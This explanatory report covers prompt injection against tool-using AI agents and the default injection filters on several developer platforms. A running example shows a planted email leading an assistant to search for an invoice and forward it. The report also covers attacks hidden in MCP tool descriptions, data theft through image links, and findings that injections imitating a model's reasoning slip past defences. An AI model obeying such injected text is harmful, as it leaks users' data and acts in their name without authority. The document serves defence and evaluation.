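# Default-on prompt injection filtering in developer AI agent platforms: what it can and cannot stop

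## How prompt injection works against an agent that uses tools

In a prompt injection attack, someone writes text that makes a large language model follow instructions that neither the software's developer nor its user authorised. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, so their output can send an email, run code or change a file. Much of what an agent processes comes from strangers, such as web pages, incoming mail and shared documents, and any of it can carry an injection. Several companies that offer platforms for building agents therefore run a filter for such text, or a related check, by default. How much a default filter can stop depends first on where the planted text enters the agent's loop and which part of the loop the filter scans.

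### One run of an agent

A run starts from the developer's system prompt, which sets out the agent's job, and the user's request. The developer also supplies a list of tools. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) describes the rest of the run as a series of turns. In each turn, the model either calls a tool or writes a final answer.

The model outputs only text, so it relies on the program around it to do things like open a mailbox. To call a tool, the model writes text in a fixed format that names the tool and gives its arguments. The program executes the call and adds the result, known as the tool response, to the model's next input. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) traces this cycle for ReAct, a common design in which a model repeatedly reasons, acts and takes in results.

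For example, a developer might give an assistant three tools for one person's email: one to read messages, one to search the mailbox and one to send mail. The user then asks for a summary of the morning's unread messages.

1. The model receives the system prompt, the descriptions of the three tools and the user's request. Its output is a call to the reading tool.
2. The program fetches five unread emails and adds their text to the end of the record. Four are routine. The fifth comes from an address the user has never dealt with, and it contains a polite request to forward the latest invoice there.
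3. The model receives the whole record again, now with the five emails at the end. It may write the summary, with a line noting that someone wants an invoice. Or it may produce a call to the search tool, looking for the latest invoice.
4. If it searches, the program returns the invoice and the record grows again. A call to the sending tool is now a plausible next output.
5. The program sends the email. The model then writes its summary, which may or may not mention the forwarded invoice.

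The text of the fifth email is an ordinary business request. If the user's accountant had written the same sentence, and the user had told the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, forwarding the invoice would have been correct. The email is an injection because the user asked only for a summary and the sender has no authority to ask the assistant for anything.

A developer cannot simply tell an agent to ignore every instruction in a tool response, because the agent must follow some of them to finish its task. Dhouib and colleagues give the example of a website that requires a code from the user's inbox before it will confirm a change. The instruction to enter the code arrives through a tool. They found that some models trained to resist injection stop at this point and ask the user for the code, even though the user had told them to complete the task alone.

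The breadth of the user's request also matters. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a case similar to the inbox example, in which a user asks an agent to respond to the night's emails and a planted message leads it to share bank statements. OpenAI advises users to give narrow instructions, because an open-ended request to take whatever action is needed leaves more room for hidden text to mislead the model. In the inbox example, the user asked only for a summary, so forwarding an invoice clearly falls outside the request. With a vaguer request, even a careful human reader might be unsure what the user wanted.

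### One sequence, with no enforced boundary

The program stores the system prompt, the request and the emails in the steps above as separate messages, each labeled with its role. Before the model processes them, a piece of code called a chat template turns them into a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of words on which language models operate. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains in its *Chat templates* documentation that special control tokens mark where each role begins and ends, but the conversation is still a plain sequence of tokens. A chat model continues that sequence, as any other language model of its type would.

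The consequence for security, according to Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, is that only those markers distinguish a tool response from the developer's instructions. The model's architecture does not separate the two, and the model runs the same computation over both.

The markers offer some protection. Mistral AI, a French model developer, uses control tokens that a user cannot produce by typing, so an attacker can't forge a role boundary by spelling one out in an email. Developers also train their models to give the system prompt and the user priority over tool responses. But that priority is a learned tendency, so it isn't guaranteed to hold.

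SQL injection is an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database can never run the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no counterpart to parameterised queries, because a model only predicts the next token. The paper concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

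That argument rests on how the models are built, but there is also experimental evidence. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zverev and colleagues that current models do not reliably separate instructions from data. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked inside several models to find out why. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations to identify which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

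They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in which every line carried the user's marker, including lines that a model had written as reasoning. The probe still gave those lines an 85% probability of being reasoning and only a 2% probability of being user text, so their style had affected the result more than the marker had. In a further test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% among the injections with the least measured role confusion to 70% among those with the most.

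The second result is a correlation, and harder injections might also differ in other ways. Ye and colleagues ran a more direct test. They took injected text that imitated a model's reasoning and rewrote it to keep the argument but remove the characteristic phrasing, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

This suggests that an email worded like a user's request is more likely to be obeyed than text in a tool response should be, though it may still fail. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake command in a web page, most of the models they tested acted on it in 0 to 2% of runs, and one did so in 26%. When the injections imitated the models' own reasoning, the rates rose to between 56% and 70%. Current models therefore resist many crude injections, but their resistance depends on the wording, which the attacker controls.

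### Who writes the text, and who is harmed

The programmer Simon Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, though a Twitter user had tried it out that May. The day before Willison's post, Riley Goodside had published examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was asked to translate a sentence and instead followed an instruction inside it. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) observed that developers were building products by joining their own instructions to a user's text in one string, the same practice that had caused SQL injection. He hoped for an interface that would take instructions and data as separate inputs, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the existing kind of model.

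In those first cases, the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of attacks by someone other than the user. They built test applications on OpenAI models, with tools to search the web, read pages, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes. They also tried their attacks on real products, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. They showed that an attacker can leave text on a page for a model to retrieve, send the text by email, or trick a user into pasting it. The resulting harms included theft of personal data, fraudulent links, false summaries and blocked services. One test application read an email, looked up the user's contacts and sent the injection on to them, much as a computer worm spreads.

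These demonstrations established that the attack route exists and leads to many kinds of harm, but they did not measure success rates. The worm ran on a mock application with prepared content, while the fraudulent links and false summaries came from Bing Chat itself. The attack on Copilot was considerably weaker when the planted text was inside a larger program.

Three attacks now go under overlapping names.

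| Attack | Who writes the text | Who is harmed | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | The user | People whom the prohibited output later hurts; the model's vendor, through embarrassment | Content that the model's safety training would withhold |
| Direct injection | The user | The developer of the application | The application's hidden instructions, or a use of it that the developer ruled out |
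| Indirect injection | A third party | Usually the user | The user's data, or an action that runs with the user's permissions |

These categories sometimes overlap. A user who pastes in an injection from an attacker's website is submitting text that a third party wrote. A user can also jailbreak a model through a direct injection, for instance by posing as the developer.

Vendor documentation adds to the confusion by often calling direct injection a "user prompt attack" or "jailbreak", and indirect injection a "document attack" or "XPIA". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that developers who equate prompt injection with jailbreaking tend to dismiss it, because they see no reason to care whether a model embarrasses its vendor. A developer who reads that a platform blocks jailbreaks may also assume that it covers the inbox example, even though that attack comes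 from a third party's email and the user did nothing wrong.

### How tools turn a bad answer into a harmful action

If the email assistant could only read the five messages and write a summary, the fifth email could at worst distort that summary. This could be harmful, but only if the user relied on the summary. If the assistant also has a tool that sends mail, it can send the invoice before the user has read anything.

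Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with special permissions that someone without them tricks into using on their behalf. David C describes language models as inherently confusable deputies, and advises developers to assume that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. For the email assistant, that means reading the whole mailbox and writing to anyone in the user's name. Microsoft notes in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* that a fraudulent link an assistant sends to the user's colleagues comes from a genuine account and passes the usual checks for forged senders.

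Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for spotting the dangerous combinations. An agent is open to data theft when it has all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to send data out

An ordinary mailbox supplies all three. Old messages are private data, anyone can send a new one, and the sending tool can transmit data to outsiders. Willison's own example is a single connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that could read public comments, read private code and publish changes.

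Even an agent with no tool for sending data can leak it by displaying an image, a route that is easy to overlook. To display the image, the user's browser requests it from whatever server the link names, and the link itself can contain the stolen data. Microsoft lists such image requests among the known routes for data theft. By mid-2025, Willison had collected reports of data theft by injection from more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. He writes that vendors fixed nearly all of these flaws quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. The fixes left the models as easy to mislead as before.

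The trifecta covers data theft, but an agent can also delete files on a stranger's instruction without having access to private data or a way to send it out. GitLab's documentation page *Security threats in agentic systems* expands the first element to include the power to modify systems as well as read private data, and makes the third element the agent's freedom to act without human approval. This version seems more useful for agents that write as well as read, because it also covers damage that sends nothing to the attacker.

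Not every injection is a security problem. Microsoft points out that the purpose of giving a model any text is to influence its output, and it uses the word "vulnerability" only for cases with a security consequence, such as lost data or an unintended action. In the inbox example, if the assistant reads the fifth email and starts its summary with the invoice, the sender has shaped the answer but nobody has lost anything.

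### Four places for a check

A developer or platform can inspect the loop at four points: the user's input, the tool response, the proposed tool call and the final output. The same attack looks different at each.

A filter on the user's input can catch jailbreaking and direct injection. However accurate it is, it will let the inbox example through every time, because the user typed only an honest request for a summary. Greshake and colleagues saw this effect in early 2023, when Bing Chat ended a session if a user typed a known jailbreak but accepted the same kind of text from a web page.

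The planted email first appears in the tool response, before the model has processed it. An injection classifier, a model that scores text for signs of prompt injection, can scan the five messages at this point and withhold any that score too high. A classifier that receives only a message's text has the same difficulty that the accountant's email raised. It cannot know what the user asked for or who the sender is, so it must judge by wording.

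A check on the proposed tool call comes later but can use more information. The user asked for a summary, but the model has produced a call that would send an invoice to an unknown address. That mismatch is visible however carefully the email was worded. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, models such a check as a gate that takes in the context and the proposed action and returns allow, review or block. The gate may be a fixed rule, an action classifier (a model that judges the proposed action) or a person. OpenAI's agent in ChatGPT pauses for confirmation before it completes a purchase, and GitLab has users approve changes proposed by its chat agents. Approval works only if people read what they approve, and it makes the agent less convenient.

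The last stage is the final output, which in the inbox example is a summary of five emails. The summary is very likely innocuous, and the invoice has already gone. A content-safety classifier, which looks for subject matter such as hate or violence, would not flag it. Checks at this stage can still help prevent data theft through links and images, because the data does not leave until the application displays the output. Microsoft blocks some of these routes with fixed rules that do not depend on recognising the injection.

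Platforms differ in which of the four points they cover by default. Even a very accurate filter at the first point does not protect the email assistant's user from the fifth email.

### Three ways to count errors

Evaluations of filters report three rates that readers easily confuse. In a hypothetical test, a filter is placed at the tool response and the assistant processes 1,100 emails, one per run, of which 100 contain an injection.

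| | Filter flags the email | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email contains an injection | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Email is harmless | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the filter lets through, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless emails that it flags, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Both rates describe only the filter. Most filters produce a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold, so moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other.

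The attack success rate describes the whole system, as the share of attack attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Suppose the platform withholds every flagged email, and the model acts on 5 of the 20 injections that get through. The attack success rate is 5 out of 100, or 5%. Testers can measure this without judging what the model wrote. Hofer and colleagues use AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces. Its checks inspect the state of the environment after each run, for instance whether an email was sent.

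The filter may contribute little to a low attack success rate. If the same model with no filter would have acted on 25 of the 100 injections, the filter cut the rate from 25% to 5%, but if it would have acted on 6, the filter cut the rate only from 6% to 5%. The false negative rate is 20% in both cases, so measuring the filter's effect requires a comparison with the undefended agent. The attack success rate also applies only to a single attempt. Someone who sends twenty different emails, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

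Dhouib and colleagues caution that an agent can have a very low attack success rate and still be useless, because giving up early or no longer calling its tools leaves an attacker few openings. The email assistant, for example, could reach a rate of zero by never opening the inbox. Dhouib and colleagues therefore report how often the agent completes the user's task, both with and without an attack in progress.

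## What developer platforms scan by default

Vendors' documentation shows which text a filter processes, what happens when it flags something and who can change the setting. The documentation is poor evidence of how often the filter is right. Vendors also revise their documentation often, so any statement about a default needs a date.

The phrase "on by default" covers four arrangements that protect developers to very different degrees:

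- A built-in check runs on every agent, and the developer has no setting for it.
- A preset check belongs to a default policy, which applies until someone changes or replaces it.
- An attachable check is already on inside a policy, but the policy does nothing until the developer attaches it.
- A recommended check is one that the provider offers and advises developers to set up.

A developer who hasn't changed any settings gets only the built-in and preset checks, and even those might only record what they find.

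### Microsoft Foundry's default policy

Microsoft Foundry is a platform for building applications and agents on language models. It groups its filters into named sets called guardrails. Each control in a guardrail specifies a risk to look for, where to look for it and what to do on finding it. A control can act on the user's input, the proposed tool call, the tool response or the final output, which are the four points in the loop where any check could go. Foundry can therefore scan the five emails in the inbox example, but whether it does depends on the guardrail in force.

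Models in Foundry use the Microsoft.DefaultV2 guardrail unless a developer assigns another. In early June 2026, Microsoft listed seven default protections for text models. Four cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm in both prompts and completions (the model's outputs), with a medium severity threshold. Two check completions for protected text and code. The last covers "user prompt injection attack (jailbreak)" in prompts only. The list does not include document attacks, Microsoft's name for indirect injection.

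Foundry has separate injection classifiers for user prompt attacks and document attacks, both called Prompt Shields, so the jailbreak entry does not cover the inbox example. Microsoft scans for user prompt attacks only at the user's input, but it can scan for document attacks at both the user's input and the tool response. The user prompt classifier recognises four classes of attack: attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversation turns, role-play and encoded text. The document classifier covers those four and six more, including information gathering and fraud. The fifth email, which asks for an invoice, would count as information gathering or fraud if it fits any of these classes.

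The default scan also covers only part of a conversation. A program that uses the Chat Completions API, a common interface to these models, sends a list of messages, each with a role. Microsoft applies its checks for user prompts to the latest message with the user role. Tool responses have their own role, so the scan apparently skips them. If a developer pastes retrieved emails into the user's message, the default classifier processes them, but it is designed to detect jailbreaks, and an ordinary request for an invoice doesn't resemble one.

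When the classifier detects an attack, Foundry blocks the request and returns an error that names the category. Nobody can edit the default guardrail, but a Foundry Account Owner can create another and assign it instead. Any replacement must keep certain controls unless Microsoft approves their removal. Microsoft's examples are the four controls for harmful content, so an Account Owner can apparently leave out the one for user prompt attacks. A program can also override the model's guardrail for a single request by naming a different one in the request's header. A developer may therefore be able to bypass the default without changing the model's settings, provided that a weaker guardrail already exists.

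Microsoft (2026) summarised its latest changes to Foundry on June 2. The changes added a guided way to set up guardrails but left the default policy the same.

### Adding a scan of tool responses

Foundry offers two ways to scan documents for indirect attacks. For an agent built in the Foundry Agent Service, the developer creates a guardrail that checks tool responses for indirect attacks and assigns it to the agent. Agent guardrails don't cover agents built elsewhere, so a developer who runs the agent loop in their own program and calls Foundry only for the model has to tag each retrieved document in the prompt and turn on the check for indirect attacks.

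Agent guardrails are still in preview, meaning that Microsoft offers them for trial. The tool must also support scanning, and a control at the tool response has no effect on tools that don't. In April 2026, eight tools supported it, including Azure Functions, Bing search and SharePoint, according to a copy of Microsoft's documentation on another website. An email reader that the developer connects through OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web services, would count as a supported tool. The list did not include tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for linking agents to outside services.

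If the classifier flags a tool response, the agent stops immediately and does not save the flagged content. In the inbox example, the user would presumably also lose the summary of the four harmless emails. Microsoft advises developers who get false positives to switch from blocking to annotating, which lets the text through with a note to the program. Foundry offers annotation for models but not for agents, so agent developers have to accept the interruptions, change what the guardrail scans or remove the control.

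Scanning also takes time, about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point by Microsoft's estimate. If the email assistant obeys the fifth email, its run includes the user's input, three tool calls, three tool responses and the final output. Checking all eight points would add roughly 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. That delay is probably tolerable when summarizing an inbox, but an agent that makes hundreds of calls would slow down noticeably.

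Microsoft also offers Spotlighting, a defence against indirect injection that rewrites each document in base-64 rather than trying to detect attacks. The encoding helps the model distinguish the document from the user's and developer's text and treat it as less trustworthy. The encoded text uses more tokens, and the model sometimes mentions the encoding in its replies, which can confuse users. Spotlighting is off by default and works only through the Chat Completions API.

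Microsoft's documentation conflicts on whether agents can use Spotlighting. According to the June 6 overview, Spotlighting is unavailable for agents, and adding it to an agent's guardrail has no effect. But on June 12, Microsoft described a questionnaire that recommends controls for an agent. According to that page, a developer who answers that the agent calls external tools gets both a check on tool responses and Spotlighting. The later page may reflect a change, or the questionnaire may add a control that does nothing. A developer who relies on Spotlighting for an agent should test whether the text that reaches the model is encoded.

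The questionnaire is the guided setup that Microsoft announced on June 2, also in preview. It covers who will use the agent, where its inputs come from, and whether it calls external tools or takes consequential actions. If a developer answered accurately for the email assistant, the setup would recommend a check on tool responses and a "task adherence" control, which is meant to catch actions that depart from the user's task. Microsoft says guardrails should suit each agent's purpose rather than come from a single default. This is reasonable advice, but it leaves protection against indirect injection to developers who know to look for it.

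### Which guardrail an agent gets

In Foundry, an agent with no guardrail of its own inherits its model's guardrail. If a developer assigns a guardrail to the agent, it fully replaces the model's. In Microsoft's example, a model has a control for violence set at one level, and the agent's guardrail sets a different level for the user's input and the output. Foundry applies the agent's level at those two points. It doesn't scan tool calls or tool responses for violence, because the agent's guardrail has no control for violence there.

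An agent's guardrail overrides its model's, so a developer can undo a security team's work without meaning to. If the team puts a strict guardrail on a model and a developer later gives one agent a new guardrail, perhaps to detect personal data, the agent has only the controls in the new one. It will probably still check for user prompt attacks, because Foundry shows a set of default controls to anyone who starts a new guardrail, but it will lose anything the team added. Microsoft lets administrators mandate minimum controls for model deployments, but those may not apply to an agent with its own guardrail.

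A guardrail on a model may include controls for tool responses. These controls have no effect on the model itself, but under Microsoft's rules, an agent that inherits the guardrail should run them. A team could therefore protect many agents through one model's guardrail, as long as no developer replaces it on an agent.

### The inbox example under the default

Suppose a developer builds the email assistant in the Foundry Agent Service and keeps the default settings. The agent inherits Microsoft.DefaultV2 from its model. The user asks for a summary of the morning's unread messages, and the classifier for user prompt attacks correctly finds no attack. The model then calls the reading tool, and the five emails enter its context unscanned.

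If the model then follows the instructions in the fifth email, its calls to the search and sending tools go through unchecked too, because the default has no controls on tool calls. The content classifiers check the final summary and find nothing to flag. Every filter has worked as designed, but the invoice has still gone to a stranger, because the model's own training was the only defence against the fifth email.

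If a control for indirect attacks covers the tool response, and the reading tool supports that control, a classifier would scan the email but might not flag such routine wording. The task adherence control might do better in this case.

### Copilot Studio's built-in protection

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool for people who aren't professional programmers, protects more by default than Foundry does. Microsoft (2025) made its protection against cross-prompt injection (another name for indirect injection) generally available there at the 2025 Build conference. By February 2026, Microsoft was describing custom agents in Copilot Studio as secure by default, with built-in blocking of both direct and indirect injection. Microsoft gives instructions for disconnecting an optional extra check but none for turning off the built-in one, which makes Copilot Studio the clearest example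 of a built-in check.

Microsoft describes the types of attack this protection blocks but, unlike for Foundry, doesn't list the points it scans or the tools it supports. A developer can't tell from that description whether it scans a particular tool's responses. Microsoft also acknowledges that the built-in protections may not be enough for organisations with advanced security needs.

In June, Microsoft (2026) published a scenario that illustrates one possible gap. A Copilot Studio agent uses a tool on an outside server through MCP, and an attacker has hidden instructions in the tool's description. The model receives that description in its list of tools, so it is neither user input nor a tool response. The agent follows the instructions, collects financial records beyond what an analyst asked for, and sends them to the server in an ordinary-looking call. The analyst receives an answer that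 shows no sign of this. Microsoft warns that "no alert may fire in default configurations", because each of the agent's actions is within its normal range. The scenario doesn't include a success rate, so it can't show how often the built-in protection would fail, but Microsoft itself doesn't expect its defaults to catch the attack reliably.

The optional extra check examines the agent's actions. An administrator connects Copilot Studio to an outside monitoring service, which can be Microsoft Defender, another company's product or the organisation's own software. Before each tool call, the agent sends the service the user's recent prompt, the chat history, the outputs of earlier tools and the proposed call with its inputs. The service then allows or blocks the call. It has enough context to detect the mismatch in the inbox example.

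If the outside monitoring service doesn't respond within one second, the agent goes ahead with the call by default. An administrator can choose to block the call instead, but then users get no answer whenever the service is slow. The feature is in preview, and it shares all of this data with the service, which some organisations may not accept.

### Defaults that log, and defaults inside a policy

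In June 2026, the GitLab Duo Agent Platform, which provides AI agents for programmers, offered three settings for prompt injection checks: no checks, log only and interrupt. The default on GitLab.com is "log only", which scans for injection and records the result but lets the request continue. HiddenLayer, a security company, receives prompt data to provide the detection. The owner of a GitLab group, which holds a team's projects, can choose any of the three settings. GitLab also uses a feature flag, a switch in its own software, to control whether the feature is available.

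Logging lets a team see how often the classifier flags harmless text before they allow it to interrupt work, and it may help them investigate an attack later. But the default "log only" setting does not stop the agent. GitLab's two example attacks both assume that the detection missed the injection, and both end with the agent posting a secret in a public comment, in one case a programmer's private key. Under the default setting, the result would be the same if the classifier had caught the injection. For its chat agents and those in a programmer's own editor, GitLab says that security depends mainly on a person approving the agent's actions.

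MuleSoft sells software that connects companies' systems, including a gateway through which agents exchange messages in the A2A format. In September 2026, MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Azure Content Guardrails Policy* listed "Enable Prompt Shield" with a default of true. The check runs only after someone applies the policy to the gateway and supplies a key for their own Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety account.

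Once in place, the policy sends each incoming request to Microsoft's classifiers before the agent receives it. If they flag an attack, the gateway rejects the request with an error. It also rejects requests when Microsoft's service fails to respond, unless the developer chooses otherwise, which is the opposite of Copilot Studio's default for a slow monitoring service. But the coverage is narrower than the policy's name suggests:

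- Messages sent over gRPC, one of the three transport methods that A2A supports, pass through without any scan.
- The policy checks the agent's responses for harmful content, but it runs Prompt Shield only on requests.
- The policy scans only traffic that crosses the gateway as A2A messages.

The limit on responses matters when one agent asks another for help. The second agent's answer becomes input to the first, as a tool response would, and may contain text from a web page the second agent read. MuleSoft's policy would scan that answer for violence but not for injection. In the inbox example, the emails would probably never reach the classifier, because the assistant fetches them directly from the mailbox rather than through the A2A gateway.

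### Checks that the developer must set up

Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for building on language models, has a Guardrails feature that can detect prompt attacks. In June 2026, AWS recommended that developers who create a Bedrock agent associate a guardrail with it and enable a default pre-processing prompt. The prompt is called "default" because AWS supplies the text, but developers still have to enable it.

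According to HKU SPACE's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, which reproduces material from an AWS blog post, a guardrail attached to an agent checks the user's input and the agent's final answer. It doesn't check outside text, such as an email the agent reads, unless the developer tags the prompts that contain it. AWS warns that guardrails on the model don't check the contents of tool calls, and that developers need to add validation between the agent and its tools.

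AWS has since made such validation easier to add. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), developers have been able since June 17 to put guardrails into the policies that control which actions an agent may take. The guardrail can then check each tool call's input and output. If a developer has routed the email tool's traffic through AWS's gateway and written the policy, this could catch the fifth email before it enters the model's context.

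AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* describes five levels of how well an organisation protects its agents. At the lowest, any validation covers only the user's direct messages, and the organisation trusts tool outputs. At the second, a guardrail with prompt attack detection mainly covers user inputs and final responses, but covers tool outputs inconsistently. An agent on Foundry's default policy would probably sit at one of these two levels, as would a Bedrock agent whose developer attached a guardrail and did nothing more. AWS expects organisations at the third level to have a control for every source of input, including tool outputs, and it notes that uneven coverage leaves the most commonly targeted routes unprotected.

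OpenAI also recommends checks to people who use Agent Builder, its tool for assembling agents from connected steps. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advised them to add a guardrail step that detects jailbreak attempts and removes personal data from user inputs. It calls these steps an effective first wave of protection but "not foolproof". Because they check the user's input, they would let through the request for a summary in the inbox example.

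Other parts of OpenAI's advice fit the example better. OpenAI tells developers to keep tool approvals on for MCP tools, so that the user confirms every operation, including those that only read data. A user who had asked for a summary would then see a request to approve sending an invoice to a stranger. OpenAI also advises developers to extract only specific fields from outside content, which makes it harder for an instruction to pass from one step to the next. An email assistant can't follow this advice fully, because it has to read whole messages to summarise them.

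### The defaults compared

| Platform | On by default | Text scanned | On detection | Who can switch it off | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Check for user prompt attacks (preset) | The latest user message | Blocks the request and returns an error | An Account Owner, apparently, by assigning another guardrail | Microsoft, June 2026 |
| Copilot Studio | Checks for direct and indirect injection (built in) | Described by type of attack only | Blocks the attack | No off switch described | Microsoft, February 2026 |
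| GitLab Duo on GitLab.com | Injection detection in "log only" mode (preset) | Prompt data, through HiddenLayer | Logs the result and continues | The group's owner | GitLab, June 2026 |
| MuleSoft A2A v1 policy | Nothing until someone applies the policy, then Prompt Shield (attachable) | Requests to the agent, except over gRPC | Rejects the request | Whoever configures the policy | MuleSoft, September 2026 |
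| Amazon Bedrock agents | No guardrail until the developer attaches one (recommended) | With a guardrail, the user's input and the final answer | Depends on the guardrail | The developer | AWS, June 2026 |
| OpenAI Agent Builder | No guardrail step until the developer adds one (recommended) | With a guardrail step, user inputs | Depends on the workflow | The developer | OpenAI, June 2026 |

Of these six platforms, only Copilot Studio's documentation describes a default that blocks indirect injection. GitLab's default may detect it but lets the agent continue. On the other four, developers who want to filter tool responses have to set that up, and on some of them, turning on the obvious guardrail isn't enough.

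### Protections in finished products

Injection filters in products for end users don't cover the agents that developers build on a platform, though a developer who has seen those filters may assume they do. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, automatically blocks malicious user prompts and ignores compromised instructions in retrieved data when it detects them. An email agent that a developer builds in Foundry instead uses the guardrail on the agent or its model, even if it works on the same mailbox.

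A filter on the mailbox could still help such an agent. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that Defender for Office 365, its email security service, would detect messages that try to manipulate AI assistants, for example to extract data or reveal a system prompt. The feature is on by default for organisations with certain business subscriptions. Defender classifies these messages as high-confidence phishing and quarantines them automatically (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft began a public preview in early July and postponed general availability from early September to early October 2026.

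If Defender quarantined the fifth email, the assistant would never read it, whichever platform the developer used. But whether Defender quarantines it depends on the mailbox owner's subscription, so a developer whose customers use many email services can't rely on this protection.

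## How an injection classifier decides, and what limits theory sets

Suppose a developer has changed the right setting, and an injection classifier now scans the five emails before they enter the model's context. Better training would stop some of the attacks that get past it, but not those that succeed because of what the classifier receives and how much computation it can do.

### From text to action

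Prompt Guard 2, made by Meta, is a typical small classifier. Its larger version has 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the models that run agents usually have billions. A filter built on such a classifier generally works in four steps:

1. The program splits the text. A small classifier accepts only a limited length, so a long web page or a batch of emails has to go through in pieces.
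2. The classifier scores each piece. It computes one number for "attack" and one for "harmless", a and h, and converts them into a probability of attack, p = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(h)).
3. The program compares p with a threshold. Usually, one piece above the threshold is enough to flag the whole text.
4. The program acts on the result. It can block the text, redact the suspicious part, or annotate the text with a warning and let it through.

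A classifier can't detect an injection in text that is cut off before it reaches the classifier. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 and a ProtectAI classifier on injections at the end of emails and tables. The test cut every input off at 512 tokens, so if any document was longer, the classifier received only the harmless part.

Developers choose the threshold in different ways. Dhouib and colleagues flagged a tool response when Prompt Guard 2 put the probability of an attack above 0.5. Biswas ran each classifier on a set of harmless prompts and set its threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceeded.

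The last step determines what the user loses when the filter flags something. Dhouib and colleagues had the classifier score each tool response separately, and replaced the whole of any flagged response with a short notice that the data had been omitted. In the inbox example, the reading tool returns all five emails in one response, so flagging the fifth would also remove the four routine ones, and the agent could report only that it had nothing to summarise. A program that passed each email to the classifier separately would lose only the fifth. In one of Dhouib and colleagues' tests, adding their filter reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 64% to 43%, presumably in part because the notice replaced information the task needed.

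Biswas's results suggest that lowering the threshold slightly, or sending text with middling scores to a person, would catch few additional attacks. Across five kinds of test data, the three classifiers assigned the attacks they missed an average probability of being harmless between 0.99 and 1.00. A threshold low enough to catch these attacks would also have flagged a great deal of ordinary text.

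### A general model as the filter

A developer can ask a general-purpose language model to look for injections instead of training a small classifier. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built such a filter in *PromptArmor*. Their program sends each piece of data to this guard model before the agent processes it and asks whether the data contains an injected prompt. If the guard answers yes, the program asks it to copy out the injected words.

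The copy often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation, so searching for the exact text can fail. Instead, the program builds a search pattern from the words of the copy, allows any characters between them, and deletes the passage that matches. The agent receives the rest. In the inbox example, the assistant would get five emails, one of them missing a sentence, and could still write its summary.

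This filter has no numerical threshold. Its sensitivity depends on the instructions given to the guard model. When Shi and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, as the guard, it did not recognize the term "prompt injection" and missed 60% of attacks. Adding a definition to its instructions reduced missed attacks to 16% but raised the false positive rate from below 0.1% to 11%. With newer models as the guard, the miss rate and the false positive rate were both below 1% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

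A general model costs more to run than an 86-million-parameter classifier, and the filter calls it for every tool response. Unlike a small classifier, a general model also follows instructions, so an attacker can write text aimed at the guard itself. Shi and colleagues argue that a model can be vulnerable as an agent and still work well as a guard. GPT-4.1 followed injected instructions in 55% of attack scenarios when it ran the agent unprotected, but it rarely missed an injection when it was used only to detect them.

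### Why a content-safety classifier misses the invoice

A content-safety classifier follows the same four steps as Prompt Guard 2, but its developers trained it on different labels. It correctly scores a request to forward the latest invoice near zero, because the request contains no violence or other harmful content.

A content-safety classifier might also flag one of the four routine emails for violence if it quoted a news report about a murder, even though the email doesn't ask the assistant to do anything. Making the classifier more accurate would not fix either error. The fifth email is dangerous because a stranger is directing the user's assistant, and the classifier's labels don't cover that. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) similarly describes injection as a failure to enforce authority consistently across text from different sources, and therefore as more than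 a content moderation problem.

In practice, injection classifiers may share some of this weakness. Biswas tested three of them in a controlled comparison that varied whether an instruction had harmful wording and whether it stood alone or inside an ordinary document. A classifier that had learned the structure of an injection should respond when an instruction appears inside someone else's document. Biswas concluded that the three classifiers responded mainly to harmful wording, and that placing an instruction inside harmless text lowered its score or failed to raise it. All three confidently passed injections that changed what the model did but mentioned nothing harmful.

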